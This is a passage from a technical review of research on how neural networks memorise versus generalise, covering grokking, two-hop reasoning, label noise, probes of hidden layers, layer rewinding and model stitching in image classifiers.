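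The network may have used the bridge entity early in training even though the measured effect was weak. On a correctly labelled training question, memory and rule support the same answer, so either can hide the effect of noising the other. The experiment does show that the network could answer without the bridge entity early on but not later, so the memory had become too weak to produce the answer by itself. Wrong labels remove this ambiguity, and in the network of Du and colleagues, erasing the bridge entity did weaken memorised answers.

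### Where the two-hop rule fails

Wang and colleagues trained a network on single facts and on two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. They kept 5% of the single facts out of all the two-hop training questions. The network learned these facts, but even after 2 million steps it could not answer two-hop questions built from them.

Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to the second step of the circuit. The network found the right bridge entity for these questions, so the first step worked. The second step takes place in the upper layers, which need their own copy of each fact, and training doesn't push the network to store a copy there unless the fact appears as the second step of some training question. When the researchers made the first four and last four layers share the same weights, the network did begin to answer such questions, though slowly. Comparing two entities'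 ages or other attributes needs no second copy, because the network can look up both facts in the lower layers at once. On that task, it generalised even to facts it had seen only on their own.

So this network learned something narrower than the general rule "follow one relation, then the other". High accuracy on new questions can hide this limit if the questions only use facts that the network has already been trained to combine.

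The need for two copies also changes the costs. With $N$ single facts and $\phi$ two-hop training questions per fact, the number of items to store is

$$\text{memorising: } (1+\phi)N, \qquad \text{rule: at most } 2N$$

At a ratio of $\phi = 9$, memorising takes at least five times as much storage as generalising, whatever the number of facts. Wang and colleagues found that a higher ratio speeds up generalisation, while enlarging the dataset at a fixed ratio does not. At $\phi = 18$, the network answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training set, so generalisation was hardly delayed.

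They present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size. It fits the efficiency argument well enough. The rule for modular addition needs a fixed amount of capacity, so it becomes more efficient relative to memorising as the number of examples grows. A two-hop rule has to store more facts as the dataset grows, so the capacity it needs rises along with the capacity needed for memorising.

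### Competing speeds, solution space and grokking without memory

To study why networks memorise first, Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long small transformers of different sizes took to learn modular division and to fit the same number of random labels. The smallest models learned the division rule faster than they fitted random labels, and they generalised without delay. As models grew, the time needed to memorise fell faster than the time needed to generalise. Across ten moduli, the model size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking (delayed generalisation) began, with a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking began in models about a third smaller than predicted.

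A model can have room to memorise its training set and still learn the rule first. Song and Ye estimate that their models store 0.785 bits per weight. At that rate, about 55,000 weights would be enough to store every label for division modulo 113 with half the table as training data, yet some models with more weights than this still generalised immediately. This may help to explain why the addition network of Du and colleagues gave true sums before memorised ones, since they chose the smallest network that could do both well, but the tasks are too different to be sure. The time to generalise also includes any memorising along the way, which Song and Ye acknowledge they could not separate.

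*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis by four of the same researchers, which found that generalising solutions occupy a much larger region of the space of possible weights than memorising ones, with no large barrier between the two. On this view, a memorising network is slow to generalise because its weights have almost stopped moving.

Their experiments support the second part of this claim. In a one-layer transformer learning $x^2 + y$ modulo 67, the distance the weights moved over 20 passes through the data fell about a hundredfold as the network memorised its training set. Randomly swapping about 1% of the weights within each layer, whenever this movement had fallen so far, substantially shortened the delay before the network generalised. Large random noise had a similar effect. If generalising solutions do fill most of the space,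 that would explain why networks drift towards them even without weight decay, which the efficiency account does not explain. But these measurements treat the network as a single point in the space of weights, so they can't show how part of a rule and part of a memory coexist inside it.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, challenge the role of memorisation in grokking. They trained linear networks with only 170 weights, which cannot memorise their training examples, on random data with two learnable patterns. A network that started from random weights learned both patterns in about 10 passes through the data. A network that started in a state that captured only one pattern stayed there for about 5,500 passes, then abruptly learned the other. With only 25 training examples, test error also stayed well above training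 error until the network left this state, which resembles grokking.

A long delay followed by a sudden improvement is therefore not enough to show that a network has been memorising. However, Ersoy and Wiesner had to put the network in the trap themselves, and its training error never fell to zero. There is direct evidence of memorisation in modular addition, where Nanda's network at first fitted its training labels just as well without the waves that make up the rule.

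### What changes when the labels are wrong

With clean labels, a network can drop its memorised answers once it has the rule, and its training loss hardly changes. Suppose the rule gives the true answer a logit 10 higher than each of the other 112 answers. The cross-entropy loss on a correctly labelled question is then

$$\ln\left(1 + 112\,e^{-10}\right) \approx 0.005$$

and memory can improve on this only slightly. On a mislabelled question, the label is one of the answers that the rule puts 10 below the top. Without memory, the loss is

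$$\ln\left(e^{10} + 112\right) \approx 10$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, losing the memorised exceptions raises the average loss from almost zero to about 0.5. A stronger rule makes the increase larger, because it gives its own answer a larger lead over the wrong label. The clean-up that ends grokking would therefore raise the training loss, so it happens only if weight decay is strong enough to outweigh the increase. With strong weight decay, the networks of Doshi and colleagues did stop fitting the wrong labels.

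The efficiency argument extends to this case, although Varma and colleagues did not test it on partly wrong labels. A network can memorise all $D$ examples, or it can learn the rule and memorise only the $W$ wrong ones. If the costs simply add up, the second option is cheaper when

$$G + cW < cD \quad\Rightarrow\quad D - W > \frac{G}{c}$$

so the number of correctly labelled examples has to exceed the critical size. With the invented costs from before and 3,800 examples, 190 of them wrong, the rule plus exceptions costs 1,390 units, against 3,800 for memorising everything. If 80% were wrong, it would cost 4,240 and memorising would be cheaper. The real balance is somewhat less favourable to the rule, because an exception that has to overcome the rule's answer should cost more than an ordinary memorised example.

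Power and colleagues had already run an experiment of this kind. They replaced the answers in up to 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations. Every network still reached 100% training accuracy in about the same time, so they all memorised the wrong answers. Up to 1,000 wrong answers hardly affected generalisation. With more than that, the networks needed a larger share of the table as training data before they could generalise, as the inequality would suggest.

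## What image classifiers trained on shuffled labels still encode

In modular arithmetic, researchers could filter out the wrong labels because they knew what the rule looks like inside a network. Nobody has a formula for recognising a coat or a handwritten 7, so researchers fit probes to an image classifier's hidden layers to test whether it still encodes anything general after memorising wrong labels.

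Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, probed the hidden layers of classifiers that did poorly on new images after training on shuffled labels. One network, trained on handwritten digits with 80% of the labels shuffled, classified only 32% of new digits correctly. A probe on one of its hidden layers got 83% right, although it was trained on the same shuffled labels. In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, they copied a linear probe into the networks' output weights, and many of the networks improved immediately.

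Both results are evidence against the overwriting account, since the hidden layers evidently keep much of what a classifier needs. They are weaker evidence that the networks learned a general rule, because probes also work well on untrained networks. The probe on the digit network did better before training than after.

### The networks and the probe

The first paper covers eight combinations of network and dataset. The networks range from one with four fully connected hidden layers to ResNet-18, a more modern convolutional design. The datasets include MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

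The corruption degree is the probability that a label drawn at random from all the classes replaces the original. The draw can return the true label, so with ten classes a corruption degree of 80% changes only 72% of the labels. Each network trained until it fitted at least 99% of its labels or had made 500 passes through the data. Most networks reached 99%, but the one trained on Fashion-MNIST at 80% corruption fitted only 92%.

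The probe, the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier (MASC), treats the activations of a layer with 2,048 neurons as a point in 2,048-dimensional space. It assigns each class a subspace, which is a flat region through the origin.

1. The experimenter runs every training image through the finished network, records one layer's activations and groups them by training label, wrong labels included.
2. The experimenter adds the negative of each activation to its group, which centres the group on the origin, and finds the directions along which the group varies most. The directions that cover 99% of the variation span the subspace for that class.
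3. For a new image, the experimenter projects the layer's activations onto each subspace and measures the angle between the activations and each projection.
4. The class with the smallest angle is the probe's answer.

Suppose the activations have length 1, and their projections onto the subspaces for "coat" and "shirt" have lengths 0.9 and 0.8. The angles are then about 26° and 37°, so the answer is "coat". The longest projection always gives the smallest angle, so the rule amounts to

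$$\text{predicted class} = \arg\max_k \sum_i \left(x \cdot p_i^k\right)^2$$

where $x$ is the layer's activations and the $p_i^k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace for class $k$. Because of the squares, MASC is a quadratic classifier and can draw boundaries that a linear probe cannot.

### Why a probe can learn from mostly wrong labels

At 80% corruption, the images labelled "3" still contain more 3s than any other digit. If the classes are equally large, 20% of these images are 3s that kept their original label, and another 8% are 3s that were randomly assigned it again. Each of the other nine digits makes up 8%.

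The effect is easiest to see with averages. Let $\mu_k$ be the average activation for images that truly belong to class $k$, and $\bar\mu$ the average over all classes. With corruption degree $c$, the average for images labelled $k$ is

$$a_k = (1-c)\,\mu_k + c\,\bar\mu$$

The second term is the same for every label, so it does not affect which $a_k$ has the largest dot product with a new activation. The first term shrinks to a fifth of its size at 80% corruption but keeps its direction. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per label, so random errors in the averages are small. A probe that uses these averages should therefore choose nearly the same classes as one fitted to true labels. At 100% corruption the first term vanishes, and MASC no longer beats the network.

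MASC compares subspaces instead of averages, but the largest group of images within each label also shapes the subspaces. Ketha and Ramaswamy tried five other probes, including one based on class averages, and found broadly similar accuracy.

This calculation assumes that a layer's activations depend only on the picture. That can't be entirely true in the last hidden layer of a network that has memorised its labels, because the output layer has to separate two pictures of a 3 that have different labels.

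### Accuracy on new images

These results are averages over three runs at 80% corruption. MASC learned from the shuffled labels, and its score is for the best layer.

| Network and dataset | Network's own accuracy | MASC | Network trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 32.1% | 83.4% | 97.9% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 28.3% | 85.2% | 99.2% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 25.6% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
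| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20.0% | 43.9% | 80.0% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 19.7% | 32.4% | 56.4% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 18.3% | 29.3% | 75.0% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 3.4% | 5.0% | 36.8% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.7% | 0.8% | 15.9% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures in two places: 34% for the fully connected network on MNIST, and about 75% versus 25% on Fashion-MNIST.

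Ketha and Ramaswamy mostly report relative gains, which can make small differences look large. For AlexNet, an older and larger convolutional network, they report a 45% gain on CIFAR-100, which is a rise in accuracy from 3.4% to 5.0%. Guessing would score 1%. On Tiny ImageNet, the gain is a tenth of a percentage point.

The gaps between MASC and the networks are generally smaller when fewer labels are wrong, because the networks do better. At 20% corruption on MNIST, MASC scored 96.9% and the fully connected network 87.4%. Below 100% corruption, MASC beat the network on at least one layer in every case except ResNet-18 at 20%, where MASC scored 67.1% and the network 67.4%.

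MASC does not always recover all the accuracy the network has lost. Even at 80% corruption, the fully connected network had scored over 90% on new digits at its best point in training, before it memorised most of the wrong labels.

At 80% corruption on MNIST, MASC gave the true label for 72% of mislabelled training images in the convolutional network but only 8% in the fully connected one. The 8% probably reflects a change that memorisation made to the layer, and not just the probe's own capacity to memorise labels. MASC does have that capacity in some networks. When Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted it to shuffled labels on an AlexNet trained only on true CIFAR-100 labels, it reproduced most of the shuffled labels. But in the same test on a fully connected MNIST network, it matched barely more of the shuffled labels than the network's own answers did.

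### Layer choice, raw pixels and untrained networks

Choosing the best layer by its accuracy on the test set inflates the probe's accuracy. With 10,000 test images, chance differences between layers should add less than about a percentage point, which hardly matters when the gap is 50 points. But this bias could easily account for the gain on Tiny ImageNet.

A larger problem is that an image already contains most of what a probe needs. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found that a linear probe trained on true labels classified about 92% of MNIST digits correctly from the pixels alone, and 98% from the layers of an untrained convolutional network. Random weights can spread the pixels out in ways that make the classes easier to separate. So the true class of an image can be readable in a hidden layer without the network having learned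 anything about it. A successful probe is therefore weaker evidence of learning than the logit lens result from the addition network of Du and colleagues, where the lens could find the true digit only if the network had done at least part of the sum.

In the fully connected networks, Ketha and Ramaswamy also ran MASC on the input pixels, and the hidden layers often gave better results. They also ran it on untrained copies of some of the networks. Above 20% corruption, MASC on an untrained network was more accurate than the trained network's own answers. A probe can therefore beat the trained network without using anything learned in training, so comparing the same probe before and after training is more informative.

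Training usually helped, but in the follow-up by Ketha and Ramaswamy, which compares the best layer of each network, MASC did worse after training in four cases: both fully connected networks at 80% corruption, and AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 60% and 80%. These include the 83.4% result on MNIST. The paper's linear probe did worse after training only on Tiny ImageNet at 80%. Whether training improved a network's layers can therefore depend on the probe used.

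Training seems to explain little of ResNet-18's result, although ResNet-18 is not one of the exceptions. MASC did best in two of its early layers, which have 16,384 activations each. During training, MASC's accuracy stayed almost flat in one of these layers and rose only slightly in the other. At high corruption, MASC on these layers was more accurate before training than the network itself was at any point in training.

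### Probes fitted with true labels

In a separate experiment, Ketha and Ramaswamy gave MASC the true training labels after the networks had trained on shuffled ones. At 80% corruption, MASC scored 95.8% with the fully connected network on MNIST, 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 65.8% with ResNet-18. With AlexNet on CIFAR-100, it scored 15.0%, three times the score with shuffled labels.

Even at 100% label corruption, MASC scored 95% on MNIST, 69% on Fashion-MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-100. The networks could not have learned the classes from their training labels, which carried no information about them. That information came afterwards from the true labels, so the experiment shows only that the layers had kept the classes separable. The 95% on MNIST is not far above what Alain and Bengio's probe got from raw pixels.

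The control with untrained networks gives a clearer result here than it did with shuffled labels. In every trained network compared, MASC with true labels did better on at least one layer than it did on the untrained version.

### How latent generalisation changes during training

In their follow-up, Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted probes at checkpoints from the random starting weights onwards to see whether the hidden layers follow the early peak and decline that Arpit and colleagues had found in accuracy on new data.

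In most networks, MASC's accuracy and the network's own accuracy rose together and peaked at about the same time. The network's accuracy then fell steeply, while MASC's accuracy on the best layers fell less and levelled off higher. Much of the decline that Arpit and colleagues measured may therefore come from how the output layer uses the hidden layers rather than from a loss of information in them. Some information does become harder to read from the hidden layers, since MASC's accuracy also falls.

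The starting weights matter here as well. MASC was well above chance before the first training step, when the networks themselves were guessing.

### Copying a linear probe into the output weights

MASC might do well because a quadratic classifier can use information that the network's linear output layer cannot. To test this, Ketha and Ramaswamy built a linear probe called VeLPIC (Vector Linear Probe Intermediate-layer Classifier). It represents each class by the direction along which activations with that label vary most. Of the two opposite directions along that line, the experimenter picks the one that points towards the average of those activations. VeLPIC predicts the class whose direction gives the largest projection.

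VeLPIC was often more accurate than MASC, especially when many labels were wrong, though MASC was much more accurate in the early layers of ResNet-18. VeLPIC also usually beat logistic regression, the standard linear probe. In most networks, the logistic regression probe's accuracy on at least one layer declined along with the network's. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that this is because logistic regression is fitted to match the shuffled labels as closely as possible. The network's output layer is trained to do the same, whereas VeLPIC only summarises each group.

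The output layer of a classifier computes one dot product per class, and so does VeLPIC. The directions found in the last hidden layer can therefore replace the output weights. If $v_k$ is the direction for class $k$ and $h$ is the last hidden layer's activations, the new logit is

$$z_k = v_k \cdot h$$

with the constant terms set to zero. This edit requires no further training and no true labels. Late in training, it immediately raised accuracy on new images in most of the networks. ResNet-18 was again an exception. None of the probes found more in its later layers than the network itself achieved, and the edit made it worse, particularly when few labels were wrong.

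The edited network gives exactly the same answers as VeLPIC on the last hidden layer, so its measured accuracy is no higher. But the edit is stronger evidence than an ordinary probe, because a quadratic probe on an early layer might find information that the rest of the network cannot use. The edit shows that the existing hidden layers can support much better answers through an output layer of the usual form. The weights for that layer are calculated from the same shuffled data, and the network could have had them, but training led it to different ones.

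Ketha and Ramaswamy also found that, after the edit, the share of training labels that several networks reproduced fell to roughly the share that were true, which is 28% for ten classes at 80% corruption. A network that gave the true class for every training image would score the same. The last hidden layer can therefore support either answer to a mislabelled image, depending on the output weights. This fits the override account, with the output weights favouring the memorised label. But like the frequency filter in modular addition, the edit changes the network, so it can't show that the original network uses the true class.

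An untrained network could also gain from such an edit. The evidence that training made the features more useful comes from the comparison with VeLPIC on untrained networks. That comparison used each network's best layer, which may not be the last.

In another experiment, Ketha and Ramaswamy made the edit after 40 passes through the data and then trained for another 60 on the shuffled labels. In many cases accuracy on new images rose and then fell again, though usually not as far as it did without the edit. The convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST kept most of the gain when corruption was low or moderate. At 80% corruption, the fully connected network on CIFAR-10 ended up less accurate than it was without the edit. Each of these results comes from a single run.

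### Comparing hidden layers without labels

A probe measures how well one kind of classifier can separate the classes. Umar, Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared hidden layers without using labels at all. Their measure, Information Imbalance, tests whether images that are close together in one layer are also close together in another:

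$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N} \times \text{average rank in } B \text{ of each image's nearest neighbour in } A$$

With 2,000 images, an average rank of 10 gives a measure of 0.01, so layer $A$ predicts layer $B$ well. If the two layers are unrelated, the average rank is about 1,000 and the measure is about 1. If $A$ predicts $B$ better than $B$ predicts $A$, then $A$ is the more informative layer.

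Umar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In very wide networks trained with moderate label noise, the last hidden layer became almost equivalent to that of a network trained on true labels, but the logits did not. The last hidden layer predicted the logits well when the labels were clean and clearly worse when they were noisy, however wide the network was. This result and the weight edit both place much of the damage at the output.

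Networks trained from different random starting weights show the same contrast. As they got wider, their hidden layers became equivalent at every noise level, but their logits did so only when the labels were clean. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on the same fully random CIFAR-10 labels and found a similar disagreement in their outputs. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but gave different and increasingly confident answers to new ones.

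A wide hidden layer may resist noise because training changes little that matters in it. On MNIST, Umar and colleagues compared layers trained on clean labels with random features, the activations of a hidden layer whose random initial weights are never trained. The two became almost equivalent as networks and datasets grew. Their result is good evidence that moderate noise leaves a wide layer usable, but it does not show that the layer contains a rule learned from the correct labels.

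### Hidden layers after training on fully random labels

On MNIST, Umar and colleagues found that training on fully random labels could make hidden layers less informative than random features. A classifier fitted afterwards with true labels also did worse on these layers, although the gap narrowed in the largest networks.

Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) found a much larger loss of information about the true classes in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, reported in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*. Their probe gave each new image the most common true label among its 20 nearest neighbours in the training set. In the earliest layer they tested, its accuracy fell only from 36.9% before training to 34.3% afterwards. At the end of the main stack of layers, it fell from about 40% to 12.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The overwriting account fits these later layers well.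 In their follow-up, Ketha and Ramaswamy also trained a ResNet-18 at 100% label corruption, but they fitted its probes to the same random labels, so their results cannot show whether the true classes were still readable.

The damage depends on the training method as well as on the labels. Anagnostidis and colleagues repeated the experiment with data augmentation, which alters each image in a new way every time the network sees it, such as by cropping, flipping or recolouring it. The network still memorised all the random labels, but the probe's accuracy at the end of the main stack rose to 76.2%. The researchers argue that the network lacks the capacity to memorise every altered version separately. To fit the labels, it has to learn what the versions of one image have in common, and features that survive such changes also help to separate the true classes. In this network, the random labels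 became readable only in the two small layers after the main stack, where the probe's accuracy on the true classes dropped to chance.

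## Swapping and rewinding layers to find where memorisation sits

Anagnostidis and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on random labels and found that the true classes could still be read from the earliest layer they tested, but barely from the later ones. This could mean that a classifier learns general features in its early layers and memorises in its later ones. Researchers have tested this idea by replacing whole layers with versions from an earlier checkpoint or from a network trained without wrong labels.

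Experiments that swap or rewind layers seem to give conflicting results. In one, restoring a single late layer undid most of the damage from memorisation. In another, replacing a single layer usually left memorised answers intact, and in a third, those answers depended on both early and late layers. The findings are easier to reconcile if the layers where a memorised answer becomes visible, which are mostly late, differ from the layers whose weights it depends on.

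### Replacing weights instead of activations

Layer rewinding sets one layer's weights back to their values at an earlier checkpoint and leaves every other layer as it was at the end of training. Write $F(z;\theta)$ for the output of a layer with weights $\theta$ that receives the activations $z$ from below. Rewinding and cross-checkpoint patching then pass different things to the layers above:

$$\text{patching: } F(z_{\text{early}};\theta_{\text{early}}) \qquad \text{rewinding: } F(z_{\text{final}};\theta_{\text{early}})$$

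A patch brings in everything the early network had computed up to that layer, so Du and colleagues could not use patching to show that their final network had retained the ability to add. Rewinding restores only one layer's earlier weights, which have to work with the activations from the final network's lower layers. If a rewound network does well on new inputs, its other layers must have kept most of what the task requires.

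A drop in accuracy after rewinding a layer need not mean that a memory was lost, because the old and new parts may not fit together, as with cross-checkpoint patching. Layers also differ greatly in how much rewinding them affects performance. *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019) reports that many convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 could be reset to earlier weights with little effect, while others could not.

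### Restoring one late layer

*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) gave the best-known evidence that memorisation happens in the later layers. The researchers mainly used VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three linear ones. They trained it on CIFAR-100 after assigning random labels to some of the images, half of them in most of the results they show.

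The first step was to measure how well each layer separates the classes. With 50 images from each of the 100 classes, and each class placed at random on one of two sides, $N$ is the number of dimensions at which a flat boundary can separate the sides about half the time. The manifold capacity is $100/N$. The more tightly a layer groups each class, the higher the capacity. If a layer does not group the images by class at all, the 5,000 images behave like unrelated points. Separating those takes about 2,500 dimensions, so the lowest possible capacity is 0.04.

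When accuracy on new images peaked, the capacity for the random labels was near this minimum in every layer, while the capacity for the true labels of the same images rose with depth. By the end of training, capacity for the random labels had risen sharply in the last few layers, and capacity for the true labels had fallen there. The early layers had hardly changed.

Like a probe, this measure shows what a layer's activations contain but not what the network uses. Stephenson and colleagues therefore rewound the layers of the finished network one at a time. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer made the network more than 90% as accurate on new images as the best checkpoint from training. The three linear layers after it kept their final weights. Although those layers had been trained to fit random labels for up to 1,000 passes through the data, they could still classify new images when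 given better activations. This is good evidence against the overwriting account for this network.

Rewinding the last convolutional layer can show that recalling memorised examples depends on that layer, but it is weaker evidence that the layer stores the memories. Everything the earlier layers compute has to pass through the last one, so rewinding it could also block memories stored in those earlier layers. Rewinding an early layer does not settle where the memories are either. Early layers were still acquiring useful weights late in training, so accuracy generally fell more the further back they were rewound.

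In ResNet-18, rewinding had its effect in the last two convolutional layers. For the last one, accuracy on new images was highest when the layer was reset to its random starting weights. The layer's final weights were probably doing harm, and random weights probably did less harm because a ResNet has shortcuts that carry activations around its layers. The improvement cannot come from general features that the layer learned early and later lost, because the starting weights precede any training.

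### Memorised answers that survive the loss of a layer

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues challenged the idea that memorisation happens in the last layers. They trained two ResNets and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In most experiments, 10% of the labels were wrong and training lasted 50 passes through the data.

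The first method, gradient accounting, compares the size of the gradients that correctly labelled and mislabelled images produce in each layer during training. In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the images mislabelled, those images together produced about as large a gradient as all the others, or roughly nine times as much per image. No layer received a much larger gradient from the mislabelled images than from the correctly labelled ones.

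The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is −1 for exact opposites, stayed below −0.75 in every layer for most of the period in which the network memorised. Maini and colleagues infer that learning the wrong labels works against learning the correct ones. Some of this opposition would appear in any case, however. Where the total gradient is zero, the two parts satisfy

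$$g_{\text{correct}} + g_{\text{wrong}} = 0$$

and their cosine is exactly −1, wherever the network stores its exceptions. A large gradient also shows only that a layer is under pressure to change, and the finished network may not need that change.

Rewinding tests more directly whether a layer is needed for memorisation. For each layer, the researchers restored earlier weights and measured how many of the wrong labels the network still gave. Rewinding the final layers had little effect, even to checkpoints from before the 30th pass, when the network had matched fewer than 20% of the wrong labels. The paper elsewhere dates the memorisation to passes 10–30, so the later of these checkpoints may already have contained some of it. The layers that mattered varied with the network and the dataset. In ResNet-50, the most important group of layers was the third on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST.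 The layers that mattered for the wrong labels also tended to matter for correctly labelled images, so rewinding them may have damaged the network in general.

To reduce that problem, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the reset layer had not been retrained on those images. This can happen if the other layers already treat a cat labelled "dog" much like a real dog. The reset layer learns from real dogs how to pass on their activations, and it then passes on the mislabelled cat's similar activations in the same way.

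Such a success shows that the network can do without the layer's own memories, but a failure proves little, because retraining may find different weights that also fit the clean images. In one MNIST run, the retrained network at first gave over 70% of the wrong labels but ended below 10%. The rest of the network had therefore held most of the memories, though the final result alone would have suggested that they were in the layer being tested.

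### Removing a few neurons

Maini and colleagues then looked for memorisation in individual neurons. In convolutional layers, they counted a whole channel (one filter applied across the image) as a neuron. For one image at a time, they used gradients to find the neuron whose removal would most increase the loss on that image with little effect on other images. They set its output to zero and repeated the process until the network's answer changed. They averaged the network's output over five copies of the image with random noise added, so that the result would not depend on tiny quirks of a single picture.

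In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, changing the prediction for a memorised, mislabelled image required removing 5.1 neurons on average, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled image. More than 90% of the memorised images needed fewer than ten removals. Removing neurons for a mislabelled image also did less damage to the network's predictions on the rest of the training set. For both kinds of image, the neurons were spread across many layers in a similar way.

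The paper concludes that memorisation is confined to a small number of neurons. But its ablation experiment shows only which neurons are necessary for an answer. Removing five neurons could also change the answer if the memory were spread over hundreds of them and only narrowly outweighed the true answer. Correct answers are supported by the general features of the class, so they should be harder to change. To test whether the five neurons are sufficient, one could transfer only their activations into a network that had not memorised the image and check whether the wrong answer appeared.

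A further experiment used a training method called example-tied dropout to separate memorisation from general rules. Some neurons in each layer are active for every training image, and each image also has a small set of its own. After training, the experimenter turns off all the image-specific neurons.

| Dataset | Wrong labels given, before | Wrong labels given, after | New images correct, before | New images correct, after |
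|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 3.1% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% | 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% | 1.4% | 89.5% | 89.6% |

A CIFAR-10 network that misclassifies 17.3% of images, with its errors spread evenly over nine classes, would match about 1.9% of the wrong labels by chance, so a match rate of 3.1% implies little memorisation. Shrinking the network doesn't explain the result, since ordinary dropout and a sparse network of comparable size both fitted over 99% of the wrong labels. The experiment shows that a network can keep its exceptions in separate neurons and still generalise. Ordinary training has no such rule for assigning neurons, so it may not produce the same division.

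### Stitching a noisy network to a clean one

Model stitching joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another. It resembles patching a complete layer of activations from one network into another on every input, except that the experimenter inserts a small trainable layer, the stitch, at the join. The stitch is needed to translate between the two networks, which may represent the same features in different neurons. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) reports that networks with the same design but different random starting weights can be joined at any layer with almost no loss of accuracy.

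In *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, Gupta, Saha and Rai (2026) used this method to compare a network trained on partly wrong labels with one trained on clean data. They tested a custom convolutional network, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at several noise levels. Replacing the noisy network's early layers with clean ones greatly reduced memorisation and improved generalisation. When they replaced all the layers up to a certain depth, the network generalised about as well as one trained on clean data. A network with noisy early layers and clean deeper ones could not memorise perfectly.

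Gupta and colleagues take the last result as a sign that deeper layers dominate in memorisation, but the two mixed networks together suggest a more balanced role for early and deep layers. Noisy deep layers lose much of what they memorised without noisy early layers beneath them, and the noisy early layers cannot memorise everything unless the deep layers above are noisy too. Testing one layer at a time can easily miss this dependence.

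A trained stitching layer between two networks makes it harder to tell how much each half contributes. Between two layers of 512 channels, a stitch that applies the same linear map at every position has about 262,000 weights. If the experimenter trains it on the noisy labels, it may memorise some of them. If the labels are clean, it may learn to correct activations that would otherwise cause errors in the later layers.

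In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu successfully stitched clustered random noise into networks trained on MNIST or ImageNet. The noise contains no image features, but if each class has its own cluster, a stitch can presumably move that cluster to where the receiving network expects the class. A successful stitch is therefore poor evidence that two networks have learned the same things. Failure to memorise despite a trained stitch is more informative, because the stitch could have helped.

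### Why the experiments disagree

The two rewinding studies measured different outcomes. Stephenson and colleagues mainly reported accuracy on new images, while Maini and colleagues counted how many wrong training labels the network still gave. A network could improve on the first measure while still giving many of the wrong labels it had memorised. Stephenson and colleagues also used far more random labels and up to 20 times as many passes through the data, so their network's late layers may have had to change more.

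Retraining a layer tends to reveal less memorisation than replacing it, because the retrained layer can adapt to what the other layers have stored. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, used both methods on 12-layer language models trained with 15% wrong labels. Their replacement layers came from a model fine-tuned on the true labels from the same pretrained weights, so they needed no stitch. The scores below are for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They measure the loss of memorised labels, scaled so that changing all 12 layers counts as 1.

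| Layers changed | Replaced with clean layers | Retrained on clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| First six | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Last six | 0.3 | 0.0 |

If retraining were the only test, the last six layers would seem to hold no memories that the first six lack. Dankers and Titov also tested the methods on memories they had confined to two layers, and advise against relying on any single method.

Maini and colleagues repeated their tests on correctly labelled but unusual images, which networks tend to get wrong unless they have trained on them. They could retrain any layer of ResNet-9 on typical images alone and still reach high accuracy on the unusual ones, so they conclude that memories of unusual images are even more dispersed than memories of wrong labels. But a layer retrained on typical cats may recognise an unusual cat through general features, without any stored memory of that image. General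 features can't explain how a network reproduces a wrong label, so the evidence from mislabelled images is stronger.

### Where a memory shows and where it is stored

Suppose an early layer gives one mislabelled cat image a distinctive activation, and a late layer turns that activation into the answer "dog". The memory depends on weights in both layers, and rewinding either could erase it, but a probe or a capacity measure would find the wrong label only in the late layer. If two early layers each mark the image, rewinding one would change nothing, and the memory would seem to be stored somewhere else.

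A network of this kind could produce most of the results above. The late change that Stephenson and colleagues measured and the late override in Du and colleagues' addition network both show where wrong labels become separable, but some of the stored information could still be in earlier layers. *Using Sliced Mutual Information to Study Memorization and Generalization* reports that all layers begin to memorise under label noise, though the earlier ones settle sooner.

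The mixed networks of Gupta and colleagues come closest to testing where memories are stored, because they vary the early and late layers separately, which the addition experiment did not do. The results suggest that memories in image classifiers depend on weights in both early and late layers, though it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the stitch.

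## Recited text and wrong labels in pretrained language models

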